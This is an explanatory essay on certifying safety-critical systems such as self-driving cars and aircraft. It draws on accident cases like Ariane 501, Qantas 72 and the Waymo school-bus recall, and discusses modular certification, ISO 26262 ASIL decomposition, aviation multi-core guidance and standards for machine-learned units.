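Successes like these usually appear publicly as side remarks in reports on failures. Crash records omit them, and manufacturers file recall reports only for defects. A company that records a success may have no duty to publish it. Waymo's first premature start at a school bus became public only because the company later recalled the software. Engineers also fix many errors before a machine enters service. Lions remarks that reviews in a programme the size of Ariane 5 successfully handle thousands of problems and potential failures,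 but the report describes in detail only the one that the reviews missed.

### Sorting the cases

Most cases fit more than one pattern. A dash means the documents do not identify that pattern as part of the accident.

| Case | Shared design | Plausible wrong data | Disabled safeguard | Locally correct action in the wrong situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | Same program in both inertial units | Diagnostic pattern read as flight data | – | Shutting down, which suits a broken chip |
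| Qantas 72 | Same filter in other A330s and A340s | Spikes in the angle of attack | – | Lowering the nose, which suits a wing about to lose lift |
| Tempe | – | Changing labels for one pedestrian | Volvo's emergency braking | – |
| Cruise | Same software in 950 cars | Wrong type of collision | – | Pulling over, which suits a minor knock |
| Waymo and school buses | Same software in 3,067 cars | Remote employee's "No" | – | Making way for a bus |

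The table includes these cases because they are well documented, so the number of entries in a column does not show how common a pattern is. The cases can show that a pattern is possible and how it works.

On Ariane, the backup shared the primary unit's design, so it was unavailable when the rocket needed it. A backup with a different design might have helped. The cars in the fleets also shared a weakness, but each met the triggering situation at a different time. Early detection and a fast update therefore matter more for a fleet, and a company can limit the damage by installing a new release in a few cars first.

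To catch wrong data that looks plausible, a receiver needs to compare several sources, as the redesigned A330 filter does. Comparison is not enough when the data are correct but the action does not suit the situation, or when there is no second source. In the Cruise and Waymo cases, the engineers had to change the rules for action to specify when the car must stay still, regardless of what else it computes.

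A disabled safeguard is the easiest of the four patterns to detect in advance, because a car can check before each journey that its emergency braking is on. Keeping it on is a harder, organisational problem, because engineers usually have a reason for switching it off. Uber's design relied more on the operator just when the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Ariane's alignment program and Waymo's function for making way had both worked acceptably before, and nobody had changed them. But the alignment program was now running on a different rocket, and Waymo's function was receiving different predictions, so their earlier record no longer showed that either was safe.

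## Can a system be approved part by part?

Approving parts separately is still attractive, even though it would have been a mistake to approve Ariane's alignment program or Waymo's function for making way based on its past record. If a car's units are well contained and their interfaces are fixed, an assessor could examine each unit once and, when engineers replace the map program, examine only the new one. A supplier could also sell the same assessed unit to several manufacturers.

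Regulators have been cautious about approving systems part by part. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) explains that they certify an aircraft as a whole, and that engineers reuse arguments from one aircraft to the next only informally. This has loosened a little since. *Reusable Software in Integrated Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2005) reports the first certification of a reusable software component, made by Rockwell Collins.

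### Assessing how a unit fails

Certification is largely about what happens when parts fail, but interfaces normally describe how parts interact when they work. The specification of Concorde's tyres covered weight, speed and heat, and included no interface between a tyre and a fuel tank. Whether a burst tyre endangers the fuel tanks can depend on where they are, so nobody can assess this hazard by examining the tyre alone. Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible.

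He considers a narrower version feasible, for programs that share computers in a particular aircraft. An assessor could examine that aircraft's engine controller using only assumptions about the program that controls the thrust reversers. Assume-guarantee contracts use the same reasoning, but here the assumptions must also cover how the other program behaves after it has failed, so each program needs a normal guarantee and one or more weaker ones.

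In the motorway car, the guarantees could look like this:

| Level | Sensing unit | Planning unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | Lists every vehicle within 150 metres | Drives at up to 30 metres per second |
| 1 | Lists every vehicle within 60 metres | Drives at up to 24 metres per second |
| 2 | Reports that it has no usable list | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre |

Rushby requires three properties of each unit. It must perform its function safely under every combination of faults in its fault hypothesis, and it must always deliver at least one of its guarantees. It must also fail in a controlled way, which means that if its internal faults are no worse than level *i* and all the units it interacts with deliver guarantees of level *i* or better, it must deliver level *i* or better.

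Controlled failure prevents one fault from causing a chain of others. Suppose dirt on the camera lens reduces the sensing unit to level 1, and the planning unit brakes hard to slow the car to 24 metres per second. The braking tips the front of the car down, so the camera covers only 40 metres of road and the sensing unit drops to level 2. The car then starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, although the dirt required only a lower speed. Engineers can prevent this by making sure the sensing unit covers 60 metres however hard the car brakes, or by adding a limit on braking to the planning unit's level 1 guarantee.

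All of this presupposes partitioning, because a contract cannot stop a failed program from overwriting another program's memory.

### Finding the assumptions

Designers of general-use units often work without knowing about each other, so their units' assumptions and guarantees will fit together only by luck. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, suggests calculating the weakest assumptions under which a unit works. He demonstrates this on a self-checking pair, in which a checker compares the results of two identical processors and the pair shuts down if the results differ. Rushby used an automatic tool to search for ways the pair could deliver a wrong result. Each time it found one, he added an assumption that ruled it out and ran the search again.

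He ended up with four assumptions. An obvious one is that two faulty processors never produce the same wrong result. Another, which is easier to overlook, concerns the processors' inputs. Suppose the pair decides whether to brake for a lorry 40 metres ahead, and a wiring fault delivers 70 metres to one processor and 80 to the other. Both processors work correctly and decide not to brake, and because their answers match, the checker forwards the decision. Designers can remove this weakness by having each processor send the checker its input as well as its result.

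That remedy does not help if both processors receive the same wrong distance, so whoever builds the pair into a car has to make sure its input is right. The sensing unit with the worn memory cell would not meet this requirement.

### What aviation rules allow

DO-297, published in 2005 by the aviation standards body RTCA, covers computers that several aircraft functions share. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it together with its own guidance. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft revision of that guidance, lets applicants claim credit for a computer or program before it becomes part of an aircraft. The credit can come from earlier work on the same project, from a previous project, or from a formal authorisation the supplier already holds.

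DO-297 calls a system "composable" if adding a program does not invalidate anything engineers have verified about the programs already there. In the earlier example of four programs sharing a 20-millisecond cycle, a new map program that fits the old three-millisecond window would leave the planning program's results valid. If the new program needs four milliseconds, the planning window starts one millisecond later. Engineers then have to reassess the planning program too, even though its code has not changed.

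Under the FAA's draft, an authorisation does not by itself show that a computer is suitable for a particular system, and the applicant is still responsible for showing that every part is correctly integrated. The draft's reasons for concern include design errors common to identical modules and a lack of assurance that separately developed items will behave as intended when combined.

Processors with several cores need extra guidance because programs on different cores can delay one another. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* in 2022, and the FAA followed with *Use of Multi-Core Processors* in 2024. Under the FAA guidance, applicants identify every channel through which programs could interfere and verify their remedy for each. Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for such processors, quotes a passage that allows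 applicants to test each program and determine its longest running time separately if they have verified their partitioning, meaning that no program can exceed its share of time or resources.

The FAA's objectives do not apply to cores that serve only as graphics processors under another core's control, although neural networks often run on such hardware. The guidance also does not cover systems that move programs between cores during operation, which excludes a computer that reorganises itself freely, as a holonic factory does.

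### Freedom from interference

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, rates safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A, the lowest, to ASIL D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could prevent it. Higher levels require more rigorous development.

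If units with different ratings share a computer, the maker must demonstrate freedom from interference, meaning that no failure can cascade from one unit to another and violate a safety requirement. Otherwise, the maker must develop all the units to the highest rating among them. ISO 26262 lists timing, memory and the exchange of information as the three routes by which one program can interfere with another. Partitions and guardians prevent much of this interference, but they don't catch wrong data that looks plausible.

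The standard also allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a unit designed for assumed requirements before anyone knows which car it will go into. This is the nearest ISO 26262 comes to approving a unit once, but the car maker must later check whether the assumptions hold, the same task that the FAA leaves to the applicant.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Suppose the motorway car must always drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road it knows to be clear, and engineers rate this requirement ASIL D. ISO 26262 lets them split it between two sufficiently independent units, here the planning unit and its checker, and develop each to ASIL B(D), where the D records the original rating. Each unit has to satisfy the requirement by itself, so the planning unit must never choose a speed that is too high, and the checker must block any command for one.

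An ASIL D requirement can also be split into C(D) and A(D), or into D(D) and ordinary quality management. The second split suits a simple, rigorously developed checker beside a learned planning unit. Aviation has a similar practice on its own scale, where level A is the strictest. Fenn and colleagues describe assigning level A to a simple monitor and level C to the complex function it monitors. When a main unit has a backup, the main unit usually gets level A and the backup level C, but Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing these levels when the main unit is learned.

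These letters measure the rigour of development and are not probabilities, so nothing in the split justifies multiplying two failure rates. What justifies it is independence. The maker has to rule out both cascading failures and common-cause failures, which for the motorway car would involve questions like these:

| What the units might share | How both could fail | Possible evidence of independence |
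|---|---|---|
| A chip or power supply | It breaks | Separate hardware for each unit |
| A network | The failed planning unit blocks the checker's messages | Fault-injection tests of the guardian |
| An object list | It omits a pedestrian | A separate source of information for the checker |
| Program code or training data | Both contain the same mistake | Separate development, and a measured overlap of errors |
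| The weather | Low sun blinds both | Sensors that work on different principles, tested in low sun |

If the maker cannot show that the two units are independent enough, both have to meet ASIL D. Even if the split succeeds, the maker still has to integrate and test the units together to ASIL D, and the combined hardware still has to meet the target of fewer than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours.

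Hardware is the easiest row of the table to deal with because an engineer can trace the power supply on a circuit diagram, whereas no diagram shows whether two neural networks will overlook the same trailer. According to ISO 26262, identical copies are generally not independent enough. The standard calls for an analysis of shared causes but sets no limit on how far errors may overlap. Two detectors of different designs might therefore appear independent in the analysis even if they share as many errors as the pairs that Nagao and Machida tested.

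### Standards for learned units

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can write requirements for a unit and trace them into its code, which they cannot fully do for a trained network. Several organizations have tried to address this problem.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions, in any industry | Published in January 2024, as guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, intended to contain requirements | In preparation in 2025 |
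| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety case for a whole autonomous product | Third edition published in 2023 |
| EASA's rulemaking on AI | Trustworthy AI in aviation | First proposal open for comment in late 2025 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Developing and approving learned units for aviation | Draft in 2025 |

The unfinished documents may have changed since 2025. Of the published ones, ISO/PAS 8800 is the most relevant to the motorway car's sensing unit. It extends ISO 26262 and a related standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction. It requires makers to derive safety requirements for the learned unit from those of the car, justify their choice of training and test data, and keep monitoring the unit after release. As a publicly available specification (PAS), it is provisional, and ISO must later turn it into a full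 standard or withdraw it.

Aviation has a more basic difficulty, because its software rules require engineers to trace each high-level requirement to detailed low-level ones and then to code, and a neural network has no obvious equivalent of the low-level requirements. According to RTCA's *Upcoming Events*, members have recommended several papers on machine learning, one of which is likely to address this problem, and the work continues in workshops in 2026.

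### Ladkin's criticism of TR 5469

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 describes AI too narrowly. The report divides an AI system into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model and other inputs to infer outputs such as predictions. It adds that the algorithm has no safety role of its own and that engineers can often treat it like ordinary software.

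Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the commands to the control surfaces, so that a pilot could still fly the aircraft after losing some of those surfaces. If the controller is the algorithm in this system, it contains the AI, and it outputs a command rather than a prediction. A wrong command can crash the aircraft, so the algorithm has a safety role. He concludes that the report does not adequately address the safety of such controllers.

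A defender of TR 5469 could reply that Ladkin has put the boundary in the wrong place. If the model is the network's trained numbers and the algorithm is the general-purpose code that runs them, the F-15's controller fits the description, and so does an end-to-end driving network. Ladkin also acknowledges that the report gives prediction only as an example of an output. But this reply is weaker for a network that continues to learn in flight. The learning code then changes the controller's behaviour after the assessment, so it has a safety role that a software library lacks. Ladkin is also right that the report defines neither term, which allows both readings.

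The dispute matters somewhat in practice, even though TR 5469 contains no requirements. Ladkin notes that courts use such documents as a guide to what the profession considers good practice.

He proposes judging a model by whether its terms are precise, its answers are accurate, and it can show the reasoning behind them. To determine whether a model is safe, engineers would have to find out which queries the rest of the system sends it and argue that it answers those accurately. This would help define what to assess, but it doesn't explain how to demonstrate that a network finds nearly every pedestrian.

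### A safety case for the whole car

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UL 4600 calls for one that covers the whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and the people who interact with it. It sets no pass mark for driving performance, so developers must choose and justify their own criteria. An independent assessor reviews the result.

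A safety argument for the whole car can cover hazards that belong to no single unit, such as the limited tyre grip that braking and steering share, or the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars at junctions where the traffic lights had failed.

A safety case can miss hazards too, because the people who write it usually set out to show that the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had missed the dangers that caused the fire. He partly blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A contract for the fuel system with explicit guarantees about leaks might have exposed that assumption, because someone would have had to verify the guarantees.

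Engineers can combine the two approaches by dividing the safety case into modules. Each unit has its own argument with stated assumptions, and the argument for the whole car refers to the units' arguments. After a change to a unit, engineers review its argument and every argument that relies on it. For Waymo's August 2025 update, they would have had to review the function for making way as soon as the predictions changed, provided that somebody had recorded that the function relied on the predictions.
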